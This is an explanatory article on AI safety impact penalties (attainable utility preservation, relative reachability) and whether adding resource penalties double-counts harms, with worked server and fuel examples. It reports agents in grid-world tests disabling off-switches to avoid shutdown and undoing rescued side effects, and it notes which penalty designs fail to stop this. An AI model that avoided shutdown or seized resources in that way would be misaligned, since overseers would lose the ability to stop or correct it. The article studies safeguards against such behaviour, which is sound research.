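# Double counting when resource penalties are combined with impact penalties

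## The two penalties and the objective that contains both

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because reward functions are easy to get wrong. A reward function covers the task and leaves out nearly everything else, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to spare whatever the designer forgot. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) describe an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. A weak version would improve industrial production, but a very powerful one could pursue the same goal by taking control of the Earth's resources and then starting on the other planets. They suggested making the AI avoid large effects in general instead of listing forbidden outcomes.

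A resource term is simpler and penalizes the agent for each unit of money, energy, compute or material. A designer could reasonably want both penalties. But resources are a large part of what lets an agent achieve anything, so a penalty on changes in what the agent can achieve already rises when the agent acquires more servers. Adding a penalty per server may penalize the same change twice. Whether it does depends on how the designer defines the two penalties and on what counts as "the same change".

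### An agent that can rent servers

Take a software agent whose job is to convert an archive of video files. It runs on two servers and can spend from an account that holds £100. During this hour only, a hosting company offers four more servers, with no end date, for a single payment of £20. The agent can take the lease and finish sooner, or carry on with what it has. (The example and its numbers are hypothetical. The penalty formulas applied to it come from published papers.)

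Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, model an agent of this kind as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of:

- a set of states (for the server agent: how much computing it has, how much money is left, which files remain, whether the offer is open);
- a set of actions;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state;
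- a reward for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for only γ<sup>t</sup> of its face value.

One of the actions, written ∅, is to do nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), this action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

The value of an action *a* in state *s*, for a reward function *R*, is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best continuation:

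$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q_R(s',a')\big]$$

where *s′* is the next state. This is the attainable utility of *R* after *a*: the most reward an agent could expect for that goal if it took *a* and pursued the goal optimally from then on.

### The attainable-utility penalty

Turner and his co-authors call their method attainable utility preservation (AUP). It needs a set of auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions that the agent does not have to maximise and that serve only to measure how its abilities change. For each of them the penalty compares acting with doing nothing:

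$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|, \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

The number λ is the impact weight. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random when testing the method in small grid worlds, and found that five were enough. Their explanation is that an agent's ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to reach others.

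In this example, the server agent has three auxiliary goals, and γ = 0.9. The first goal gives a reward of 1 per hour for each server's worth of computing available, the second gives 1 per hour for each £10 in the account, and the third gives 6 per hour as long as a certain log file exists. The lease takes effect from the next hour.

| Auxiliary goal | Value if the agent does nothing | Value if it takes the lease | Change |
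|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 20 | 56 | +36 |
| Money | 100 | 82 | −18 |
| Log file | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The absolute changes add up to 54 and the scale is 180, so the ratio is 0.30. With λ = 0.5, the agent receives a penalty of 0.15 for the lease, partly for power gained (the computing goal) and partly for an opportunity cost (the money goal).

λ is the amount subtracted from the agent's reward for a change as large as everything it could have attained after doing nothing. Reaching the goal in the grid worlds was a change of this size, because it ended the episode and the agent could no longer attain any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equalled the scale, so their ratio was 1 and the agent's net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished.

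The absolute value makes the penalty apply to gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose it with shutdown in mind. An agent that avoids shutdown ends up able to do more than if it had done nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that gain.

Dividing by SCALE needs more care. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, warns against any denominator in a utility function that can get close to zero. AUP could run into this problem with the server agent. Suppose the whole system shuts down at the end of the hour unless the agent acts. Doing nothing now yields only this hour's auxiliary rewards, 2 + 10 + 6 = 18, while staying on yields 180. The ratio is 162/18 = 9, thirty times the ratio for the lease. AUP is meant to penalize avoiding shutdown to some degree, but the penalty here is this large in large part because the denominator is small. AUP also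 allows a different scale, the penalty of some mild action.

### Relative reachability

The other main impact penalty starts from states instead of goals. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

$$\text{Reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\, \gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps that the policy takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ<sub>r</sub> is a discount factor of its own. With γ<sub>r</sub> = 1, reachability is simply the best achievable probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability then averages the losses over all states:

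$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\big(\text{Reach}(s'_t;s)-\text{Reach}(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state the agent is in and *s′<sub>t</sub>* is the state it would otherwise be in. Because of the maximum with zero, only lost reachability counts. Suppose the server world has ten states, and six stay reachable if the agent does nothing. The lease makes two of those six permanently unreachable, because they need a balance above £80, and makes three new states with more computing reachable. The penalty is 2/10 = 0.2, and the three new states add nothing to it.

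An earlier, simpler measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It reached its maximum after any irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking one vase was the same as for breaking a hundred. Averaging over all states makes the penalty larger when the agent breaks more vases.

Krakovna and colleagues write both penalties as a weighted sum of differences in value between the baseline state and the actual one, with each difference passed through a function that either keeps only losses or takes the absolute size. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), uses the same scheme. The weights inside the sum differ between papers, so copying a value of λ from one paper into another's formula can give the wrong penalty. Krakovna's version of the attainable-utility measure divides by the number of auxiliary rewards and compares the states themselves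 instead of the actions that lead to them. For the lease, it gives (40 + 20 + 0)/3 = 20, while Turner's formula gives 0.30. A weighted penalty of 0.15 therefore requires a λ of 0.0075 in Krakovna's version and 0.5 in Turner's.

Both penalties also need a baseline, the course of events with which they compare the agent's action. There are three common choices:

- **Starting state.** The comparison is with the world as it was when the agent began. The agent then has a reason to stop changes that have nothing to do with it. In one of Krakovna's test environments it takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it.
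- **Inaction.** The comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt then has a reason to put it back afterwards, because in the comparison world the vase broke.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The comparison is with doing nothing at this step only, so each change counts once. AUP as written above uses this baseline.

Naiff and Goel point out that people sometimes want an agent to undo its own effects, as when a robot closes the door behind it. Returning leased servers after the job is another example, and the stepwise baseline handles it badly. Returning them lowers the agent's attainable utility for the computing goal compared with doing nothing, so AUP penalizes the return as well as the lease.

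A one-step comparison can also miss delayed effects, such as a script the agent starts now that will order servers tonight. Both research groups handle this by using the agent's model to simulate some steps of inaction after the action and after the baseline, then comparing the results.

### The resource term

Let C be the amount of a resource that the agent is penalized for at a given step, and let μ, the resource weight, be the penalty per unit. The amount can be what the agent acquires, what it holds or what it uses. For example, the agent might lease the four servers, keep them for ten hours and run them for six.

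- **Acquisition** counts what the agent newly obtains: 4 servers, once.
- **Holdings** count what it controls at each step: 4 servers for 10 hours, or 40 server-hours.
- **Consumption** counts what it uses up: 24 server-hours.

These bases encourage different behavior. A penalty on consumption doesn't penalize an agent for hoarding idle machines, and a penalty on acquisition doesn't penalize it for running the operator's existing machines at full capacity. A penalty on holdings is tiny for an agent that rents a thousand servers for a minute. The bases are also measured in different units, so a μ set for one is meaningless for another.

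A resource term is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A cloud provider already meters servers and bills for them, whereas the agent has to estimate attainable utility separately for each auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default and trained their learning agent for 6,000 episodes in worlds a few squares across. Resources are also useful for most goals, so they are sensible to watch when nobody knows which wrong goal an agent might pursue. The paperclip maker wants the Earth's resources, and an AI with a very different large project would want them too.

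### The combined objective

With both terms in place, the agent's reward at each step is

$$R(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\, I(s,a) \;-\; \mu\, C(s,a)$$

where I is either impact penalty: PENALTY/SCALE for AUP, or relative reachability. This is a construction from the parts above and not a formula that Turner or Krakovna published. For the lease, with I from AUP, λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.02 per server acquired, the total charge is 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23.

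Notation varies across papers on impact penalties. Krakovna and colleagues write the impact weight as β. Armstrong and Levinstein write their objective as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R is the impact penalty and μ is the impact weight. In the combined objective, R is instead the task reward and μ is the weight on resource use.

One proposal in their paper measures impact by comparing the likely values of a vast number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, with and without the AI. They exclude the AI's own electricity consumption because it depends too directly on whether the AI is switched on. A penalty on that electricity would therefore cover something the impact measure leaves out. AUP has no such exclusion, and its sum includes anything that changes what the agent could achieve for some auxiliary goal.

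### When two charges count one harm

Double counting means penalizing one harm through two terms. If a single action causes two harms, penalizing the agent for each of them is not an error.

In a variant of the server example, the operator's finance department pays the £20 from an account the agent cannot touch. The agent's own balance stays at £100, only the computing goal moves, and the impact ratio falls to 36/180 = 0.20, which gives an impact penalty of 0.10. The resource term adds 0.08 as before, for a total of 0.18. Whether that total is too high depends on why the designer chose μ, since the formula and the agent's behaviour are the same either way. If μ was chosen to reflect the invoice, the total is not too high, because the operator is £20 poorer and the agent is more powerful, and a designer who minds both should penalise both. If μ was chosen out of worry about what an agent with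 six servers might do, the impact penalty already covered that worry, and the agent is penalised 0.18 for a harm the designer meant to penalise by 0.10.

In the original version, the agent pays from its own account and the double counting is partial. The lower balance accounts for 0.05 of the 0.15 impact charge, so a μ meant to cover the bill overlaps with only that part.

Decision analysts have long dealt with this problem. In multi-criteria decision analysis, they score each option on several criteria, multiply the scores by weights and add them up, which is the same kind of calculation as the combined objective. Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British government departments, rule out double counting because an effect that enters twice will probably get more weight than it deserves. For example, transport appraisals sometimes list both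 the number of accidents avoided and the money saved by avoiding them. They consider it fine to show decision-makers both figures, as long as the analyst removes the overlap before anyone uses the table to choose. Similarly, a dashboard can safely display an agent's server counts next to its impact scores, but double counting becomes a problem when both go into the reward.

Dodgson and colleagues also offer a test for double counting, using the example of a drug company that ranks new compounds by commercial value and by unmet medical need. These criteria look like one thing counted twice, since a widespread and serious disease is also a large market. The test compares two compounds with the same cost, the same expected return and the same score on everything else, where one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it values medical need beyond the money, and both criteria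 can stay even though their scores will tend to rise and fall together. Dodgson and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge double counting objectively, without knowing the values of the organisation that is choosing.

The test applies almost unchanged to the combined objective. We hold the agent's attainable utility fixed for every auxiliary goal, vary the resource, and ask whether the designer still cares. The designer does care about the finance department's invoice, because a free lease is better than one that costs £20. But hardly anyone would mind whether the agent takes four fast servers or eight that run at half the speed, if the price and the effect on every auxiliary goal are the same. A penalty on the *number* of servers therefore doesn't represent a separate harm. A designer who distrusts the attainable-utility estimates might still prefer fewer servers. That can be a good reason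 to keep the second penalty, but it would then be a second measure of the same harm.

Under newer British guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), performance on one criterion should not directly drive performance on another, but correlation alone is no reason to drop a criterion. The two approaches give the same result for the server agent. More servers directly increase attainable utility, so the server count fails this test. The invoice passes because it does not make the agent more powerful; the lease causes both the invoice and the added power.

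*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024) gives a related rule that explains why counts of equipment often fail. Objectives should state what people need and leave open how to get it. If the objective is more training capacity, for instance, "maximise the number of trainers" does not belong under it, because hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity. Servers relate to an agent's power in roughly the same way, since acquiring them is only one way to gain power.

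Analysts who know these rules still break them. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, a review of models for judging drugs for rare diseases, cites a professional guideline that criteria should not be redundant or overlap. It then describes a model that scores effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, budget impact and annual cost per patient as separate criteria, counting cost three times and effectiveness twice.

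A weighted sum can be invalid even after the overlap is removed. *Incorporating MCDA into HTA*, which covers the same kind of health assessment, lists preferential independence as a second condition besides non-overlap. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines a pair of criteria as preferentially independent when the trade-off between them does not depend on the level of the others. The combined objective assumes this about task reward, impact and resources, but the assumption could easily fail. A designer might accept four extra servers in return for a faster job when the agent can do little besides convert video, but refuse the same trade if the agent also has the passwords to the company's other systems. No single μ can represent both preferences, even if the two penalties have no harm in common. Keeney thought an additive form may still be a good approximation where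 the conditions do not hold exactly.

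## How an attainable-utility penalty already charges for resources

The impact penalty on the server agent's lease already increased with each server. The computing goal contributed 36/180 = 0.20 to the ratio of 0.30, or 0.05 for each of the four servers. With λ = 0.5, that comes to 0.025 per server, more than the 0.02 that the resource term then added. The lower bank balance contributed the other 0.10, or 0.005 per pound. The overlap rate, k, is the amount by which the impact penalty rises per unit of resource, other things equal. Multiplying k by the impact weight, λ, gives the implied resource price, λk, which applies even if the designer never writes a resource term.

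AUP penalizes gaining resources by design. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), the post that set out AUP, names resource acquisition as one of three basic drives that the penalty should neutralize, along with self-improvement and self-protection.

### Opportunity cost and instrumental convergence

Turner's starting point is that impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals. Resources can change that ability in either direction:

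- **Opportunity cost.** Resources that an agent commits to one goal are no longer available for others. Making one paperclip is a small impact because nearly all of the agent's energy remains. Turning the planet into paperclips is a huge one, partly because nobody gets the energy back.
- **Instrumental convergence.** Some steps, such as gaining money or computing power, help with most goals. An agent that develops a powerful general-purpose algorithm can do better at almost anything, so the impact is large. If it only tunes its method for the task at hand, its other abilities hardly change.

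The lease does both, and AUP adds the two changes together instead of setting one against the other.

How much resources help with most goals depends on the goals and the environment. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that in a range of situations most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open. That supports a positive k, but the result is about which behavior is optimal, so it doesn't measure how much each extra server or pound increases attainable utility.

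*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a simpler result about added options. If the environment, the goal and the history are fixed, and a new resource only adds options while the old ones keep their value and require nothing extra, then the best expected value the agent can attain cannot fall. Such a resource therefore raises the attainable utility of each of AUP's auxiliary goals or leaves it unchanged. Real acquisitions take time and can provoke a response from other people, so some goals may become harder to achieve. AUP penalizes those losses as well as gains, so an acquisition can carry a large penalty even if it doesn't benefit the agent overall.

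A given resource is also useless for some goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats money, energy and compute as all-purpose resources that increase an agent's power, but concedes that assuming they help with *any* goal is a considerable idealization. The server agent's log-file goal is one such exception.

### The "no free attainable utility" theorem

The 2018 version of AUP uses a far larger auxiliary set of goals than the later grid-world experiments. Each goal is a function that gives a score between 0 and 1 to a history, which is a sequence of the agent's actions and observations. The set contains every computable function of this kind that assigns 0 to the empty record following shutdown. Functions that shorter programs can compute get more weight in the penalty. Attainable utility covers only the future, up to a fixed horizon. Turner compares this to counting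 the additional dollars someone could get within a year by acting optimally, not the dollars they already have.

The theorem concerns an agent with its own goal u<sub>A</sub> that has seen the history *h* and is considering the action *a*:

$$Q_{u_A}(h,a)\neq Q_{u_A}(h,\varnothing)\;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a } u\neq u_A \text{ with } Q_u(h,a)\neq Q_u(h,\varnothing)$$

In words, an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve some other goal.

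Turner's proof idea starts with the case where the action raises the attainable utility of u<sub>A</sub>. The agent controls its own actions completely in either case, so the increase must come from a higher chance of some observation that scores well under u<sub>A</sub>. Any other goal that gives this observation a high score also becomes more attainable, and the set of all computable goals contains such a goal. The argument for a decrease is similar.

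This sketch is a little loose, because an action can make one good observation more likely and another less likely. But the conclusion also follows directly from the definitions. Take the goal that gives every history exactly half the score that u<sub>A</sub> gives it. It is a different function, it belongs to the set, and its attainable utility changes by half as much. (This shortcut is not Turner's.)

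The shortcut also shows how weak the guarantee is. The "other" goal may be a scaled copy of the agent's own, and the theorem sets no minimum size for the change. The guarantee also requires the auxiliary set to contain every computable goal. If the server agent's only auxiliary goal were to keep the log file, the lease would incur no penalty, however useful the servers were for converting video. Turner expected small random sets to work anyway, because he thought power helps to achieve almost any goal. Later experiments with five random goals fit that theory, but they took place in grid worlds with crates, vases and off-switches, where the agent could not accumulate money or energy, and they provide no estimate of k.

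### One paperclip as the unit of impact

Attainable utilities have no natural unit, so the designer needs something to compare a penalty with. Turner's 2018 solution was an imaginary device that, on receiving a signal, spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The agent estimates how much using the device would change attainable utility across all goals, and this amount is the ImpactUnit. The designer chooses a number N, and the agent then maximizes

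$$u_A - \sum_{k}\frac{\text{Penalty}_k}{N\cdot \text{ImpactUnit}}$$

where *k* in the sum simply numbers the actions in the plan. Since u<sub>A</sub> never exceeds 1, the agent will not take any action whose penalty is greater than N paperclips' worth.

Hardly any goal depends on whether the world has one more paperclip, so the device matters because of the energy it uses. Turner bases the unit on immediate effects to isolate this resource use, and describes it as capturing a minuscule dent in the available resources. The original AUP therefore expressed every impact, whether a broken vase or a disabled off-switch, as a multiple of a small use of resources.

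This implies a penalty per unit of energy, although the post does not derive one. Suppose a paperclip takes 0.01 units of energy, N is 10,000, and, for small amounts, the effect on attainable utility is proportional to the energy spent. Spending one unit then has the impact of 100 paperclips and incurs a penalty of 100/10,000 = 0.01. At that rate, spending 100 units would cancel out the highest score the agent could get.

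### Deriving the implied resource price

The later AUP formula usually divides by SCALE, the total attainable utility after doing nothing, instead of by the effect of making a paperclip. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates AUP with the same ratio, so this version is still current. This version also implies a penalty on resources. The derivation below illustrates this using the published formula, but it is not a published result.

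Suppose the agent holds a stock *w* of some resource, and the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal is proportional to w<sup>β</sup>. If β = 1, doubling the stock doubles what the agent can attain. If β = 0.5, doubling the stock raises it by about 41%, so there are diminishing returns. If β = 0, the resource makes no difference. When the stock changes by Δw, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}}=\frac{\big|(w+\Delta w)^\beta-w^\beta\big|}{w^\beta}=\left|\left(1+\frac{\Delta w}{w}\right)^{\beta}-1\right|\approx \beta\,\frac{|\Delta w|}{w}$$

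The approximation holds for changes that are small compared with the stock. Dividing by the size of the change gives

$$k\approx\frac{\beta}{w},\qquad \text{implied resource price}=\lambda k\approx\frac{\lambda\beta}{w}$$

For example, let w = 100 and β = 0.5, so that k is about 0.005. The agent buys 10 units with money from an operator's account that none of the auxiliary goals depends on. The scaled penalty is √1.1 − 1, or about 0.049. Turner and colleagues used a default of λ = 0.67 in environments where completing the task earned a reward of 1. With that weight, the purchase reduces the agent's penalized reward by about 0.033, and the implied charge is about 0.0034 per unit.

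The agent then spends those 10 units on its task, so its stock falls from 110 back to 100 and it incurs a penalty of 1 − √(100/110), or about 0.047. The two penalties add up to about 0.095 before weighting and 0.064 after, although the agent ends up with the stock it started with. If it had taken the 10 units from its original stock and bought nothing, the penalty would have been about 0.051 before weighting.

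AUP penalizes an agent both for leasing servers and for returning them. Turner saw this as an advantage. In the 2018 post, he proves that no later action can reduce the sum of penalties so far, so an agent cannot do something drastic and then cancel the penalty by reversing it. But the same rule means that an agent that buys fuel and burns it is penalized for both steps.

The penalty also depends on what counts as one action. If the agent's model treats "rent ten units and use them up" as a single step, the stock is 100 before and after, and the penalty for the change in stock is zero. Turner notes that dividing actions more finely can raise the total penalty but never lower it, by the triangle inequality (the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour). Treating the rental and the use as separate steps is one such division.

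### What makes the price higher or lower

The penalty per unit, k, falls as the agent gets richer, because SCALE grows with the agent's abilities. At a wealth of w = 1,000, k is about 0.0005, a tenth of its earlier value, so the agent would have to acquire 100 units to incur the 0.049 penalty that 10 units incurred before. With the paperclip unit, the ImpactUnit shrinks along with the effect of the purchase, because the energy for one paperclip barely affects a richer agent. The table shows the penalty for acquiring 10 units under both methods, with β = 0.5 and the earlier figures for the paperclip and N.

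| Stock before the purchase | Divided by total attainable utility | Divided by N paperclips' worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 0.0050 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.100 |

The trends in the last two columns can be compared, but the levels can't, because N is arbitrary. With the paperclip unit, the penalty per unit of resource hardly depends on wealth. This fits an example in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, in which an agent has a solar system's worth of matter optimized for computing. Turner expects the agent's impact budget to stay about the same, because the agent keeps recalculating the unit, though it might make several times as many paperclips by using the budget more efficiently.

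Turner also suggests using the smallest unit ever calculated. An agent whose resources fall from 1,000 units to 100 would keep the unit calculated when it had 1,000, and its penalty for each unit of resource would be about 3.2 times as large as before.

With SCALE, growing gradually incurs a smaller total penalty than growing all at once. Going from 100 to 1,000 units in one action gives a penalty of √10 − 1, or about 2.16. Spread over many small purchases, the total approaches 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15, because each purchase raises the denominator for the next. The triangle inequality doesn't rule this out, since it requires a fixed denominator. Every doubling in small steps adds about 0.35, so the penalty for going from one million units to two million is no larger than for going from 100 to 200.

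**Goals that don't need the resource.** If all the auxiliary goals are already satisfied, or none of them uses the resource, β is zero and so is k. Extra stock can also stop affecting a goal's attainable utility, which is measured only up to the horizon. An agent with more fuel than any goal could use in that time can therefore burn the surplus without a penalty from this formula. Turner raised a version of this in 2018, asking what happens if an agent uses up everything except what it needs within the horizon.

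Unaffected goals also lower the scaled penalty, because they add to SCALE but not to PENALTY. Without the log-file goal, the ratio for the server lease would be 54/120 = 0.45 instead of 0.30. Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards also lowers the ratio, and a designer may need to add one because this form of SCALE requires positive rewards. An extra reward of 1 per hour for each of the three goals doesn't change how to pursue them, but it adds 30 to SCALE and lowers the ratio to 54/210, or about 0.26. Turner and colleagues introduced the scale to make the penalty roughly independent of the size of the auxiliary values, but it corrects for multiplying them by a constant and not for adding one.

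Most purchases swap one useful resource for another. Suppose the agent holds 100 units of money and 100 of computing, and its attainable utility for each auxiliary goal is proportional to the square root of their product. If the agent pays 10 units of money for 10 of computing, attainable utility is multiplied by √(0.9 × 1.1), and the penalty is only about 0.005. That is about a tenth of the penalty for getting the same computing for free.

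The result is very different if half the goals depend only on money and half only on computing. With equal starting values, the same exchange incurs a penalty of about 0.050, because the losses for one group don't cancel the gains for the other. The overlap rate therefore depends on the auxiliary set as well as the resource, and a designer who draws the goals at random doesn't know the rate in advance.

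**Offers that stay open.** So far the agent has had to take the resource now or lose the chance. Attainable utility assumes that the agent pursues each goal optimally from the next step on, which for a computing goal includes leasing servers whenever it can. If the same four servers were permanently on offer, doing nothing would only delay the lease by an hour. The value of the computing goal after inaction would be 52.4 instead of 20, and leasing now would raise it by 3.6 instead of 36. The computing part of the ratio would fall from 0.05 to about 0.004 per server. The £20 would still count almost in full, because the agent cannot get it back.

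Simulating longer periods of inaction, which catches delayed effects, would not help here. It works in Turner and colleagues' example of an agent that can disable its off-switch now or one step later, because the agent shuts down during the simulated wait. But the server offer stays open however long the simulated wait is, so the agent is still only an hour away from having the servers.

### Fuel, money and reachable states

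Relative reachability also takes resources into account, but it mainly penalizes using them up. Turner and colleagues treat it as a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to be in a particular state, and only decreases in the agent's ability to achieve these goals count. Spending a limited supply of fuel or money can reduce the states the agent can reach, which increases the penalty.

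In this illustration, a robot on a large open floor uses one unit of fuel to move one square in any of four directions and cannot refuel. We set γ<sub>r</sub> = 1, so only whether the robot can reach a square matters. With 10 units of fuel it can reach 221 squares, counting the one it is on. If it burns one unit, it can reach 181, a loss of 40. With 20 units, burning one loses 80 squares. The penalty divides these losses by the total number of states, which stays fixed, so the penalty per unit of fuel rises as the supply grows, whereas under AUP with SCALE it falls. Once the tank holds more than enough fuel to reach every corner of the floor, burning the surplus adds no penalty.

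These figures treat each square as a state. If the state also includes the fuel level, burning a unit of fuel also makes every state with a fuller tank unreachable, so the penalty is larger. If the robot can refuel, no state becomes permanently unreachable, but with γ<sub>r</sub> below 1 the robot would still incur a small penalty for the extra steps that refueling takes.

Money often affects the penalty through thresholds instead. In the server world, two of the ten states need a balance above £80. The agent can spend £19 of its £100 without losing either of them, but spending the twentieth pound makes both unreachable and raises the penalty from 0 to 0.2. The penalty averages 0.01 per pound over the £20 lease, but no single pound adds that amount.

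Relative reachability doesn't count newly reachable states, so a robot could fill a second tank, or a hundred, without increasing its penalty. Turner raised this objection in 2018, arguing that relative reachability doesn't seem to discourage instrumental convergence. He thought it might even give an agent more reason to avoid shutdown, since a switched-off agent can't reach any of the states it could reach before.

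## Which combinations charge the same change twice

AUP penalizes a robot for filling a second fuel tank because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability doesn't penalize this, because it counts only losses. Whether a resource penalty repeats an impact penalty therefore depends on which changes the impact penalty counts, and on whether the resource penalty applies when the agent acquires, holds or consumes resources.

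An impact penalty can count any change in ability, decreases only, or increases only. If *d* is the change in attainable utility for one auxiliary goal, then

$$|d| = \max(d,0)+\max(-d,0)$$

so an any-change penalty is the sum of an increase-only penalty and a decrease-only penalty with the same weights. For the server lease, the any-change ratio of 0.30 consists of 0.20 for the extra computing and 0.10 for the lost money.

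### The nine combinations

Suppose an agent has 100 units of fuel, and its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal is proportional to the square root of its fuel stock. It gets 10 more units for free, keeps them for five steps and then burns them. The numbers in the table are AUP ratios under the stepwise baseline, before multiplying by λ. They are derived here from the published definitions, not taken from a published result.

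| Resource term on | Any change | Decreases only | Increases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Overlap (impact 0.049) | No overlap (impact 0) | Overlap (impact 0.049) |
| Holdings | Overlap at purchase (0.049), then the resource term alone | No overlap while the agent holds the fuel | Overlap at purchase (0.049), then the resource term alone |
| Consumption | Overlap (impact 0.047) | Overlap (impact 0.047) | No overlap (impact 0) |

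"Overlap" here means that both terms respond to the same change. Whether they also count one harm twice depends on why the designer chose μ.

A decrease-only penalty doesn't apply when an agent gains fuel or servers, because gaining them doesn't reduce what the agent can do. If μ, the penalty on acquiring resources, represents the danger of an agent with six servers, it is the only penalty for that danger. If μ represents the price of the servers, it counts the same change twice, because the decrease-only penalty already covers the drop in the agent's bank balance.

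A penalty on consumption mostly repeats a decrease-only penalty, since burning fuel leaves the agent able to do less. But the two may not match for every unit consumed. In the server world with ten states, for example, only the charge per pound spent applies until the agent's balance falls to £80.

An increase-only impact penalty, by contrast, overlaps with a penalty for acquiring resources but not with one for consuming them, because an agent that burns fuel only loses ability. If a resource doesn't help with any auxiliary goal, only the resource penalty applies to acquiring it.

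An any-change penalty overlaps with penalties on both acquiring and consuming resources. A designer who combines all three would penalize the agent four times for the same 10 units of fuel, twice when it acquires them and twice when it consumes them. Since the impact penalty already covers both lost options and gained power, a resource term adds little as a measure of ability. It can still represent a harm that no auxiliary goal reflects, such as the finance department's invoice.

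Under the stepwise baseline, an any-change or increase-only impact penalty overlaps with a holdings penalty only when the agent acquires the servers. After that, the agent would still have them if it did nothing, so keeping them adds no impact penalty and only the holdings penalty continues.

However, the penalty at purchase already reflects those later hours. The computing goal gained 36 because four more servers add 4 per hour from the next hour on, with a discount factor of 0.9. A holdings charge of μ per server-hour, discounted the same way over the same hours, totals 36μ. The weighted impact penalty for the extra computing is 0.10, so a μ of about 0.0028 would double the total penalty for it, even though the two charges rarely fall in the same hour.

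The charges differ more if the agent returns the servers early. The holdings charge then stops, but an any-change or decrease-only penalty applies to the return. With six servers and £80, the agent's total attainable utility is 200. Giving up four servers lowers this total by 36, which adds a weighted penalty of 0.09 but reduces holdings charges by 36μ. If μ is below 0.0025, the penalty is larger than the reduction, so the agent does better to keep the servers forever, even if they are idle. Under an increase-only penalty, it can return them without a penalty.

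### Why AUP penalizes gains as well as losses

The any-change version overlaps with every kind of resource term, so a designer needs a good reason to use it. Turner and colleagues chose it to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. They tested that choice in an ablation study, which changes one part of a method at a time to find out which parts matter.

The study used five small grid worlds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the researchers deducted 2 from a score it couldn't observe if it caused the side effect:

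- **Crate:** pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again.
- **Person:** bumping into someone who is pacing back and forth.
- **Shutdown:** disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. The best outcome is to leave the switch alone and not finish.
- **Offsetting:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back.
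- **Interference:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

Apart from the standard agent, which had no impact penalty, the agents in this table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world.

| Agent | Changes penalized | Baseline | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Any | Stepwise inaction | None |
| Decrease-only AUP | Decreases | Stepwise inaction | Shutdown |
| AUP with fixed inaction | Any | Inaction from the start | Offsetting |
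| Relative reachability | Decreases | Inaction from the start | Shutdown, offsetting |
| AUP with starting state | Any | Starting state | Shutdown, interference |
| Standard agent | None | None | Crate, person, shutdown |

Decrease-only AUP differs from full AUP only in ignoring increases in attainable utility, and it failed only the shutdown test. Disabling the off-switch incurred no penalty because it didn't lower the agent's attainable utility for any auxiliary goal. AUP with fixed inaction differs from full AUP only in its baseline, and it failed only the offsetting test. Relative reachability counts only decreases and uses the fixed inaction baseline, and it failed both tests. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it penalized any change and used the stepwise baseline.

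Penalizing any change was not enough to stop the agent from disabling the switch. A model-free version of AUP, which compared acting with only one step of inaction, also disabled it unless λ was above 1, because the shutdown came a step too late for the comparison to capture most of the difference.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same effect of direction in their own off-switch experiments. With the fixed inaction baseline, agents with the decrease-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents with the any-change versions didn't. They add that this result does not hold in another test world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also note that penalizing any change can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases does.

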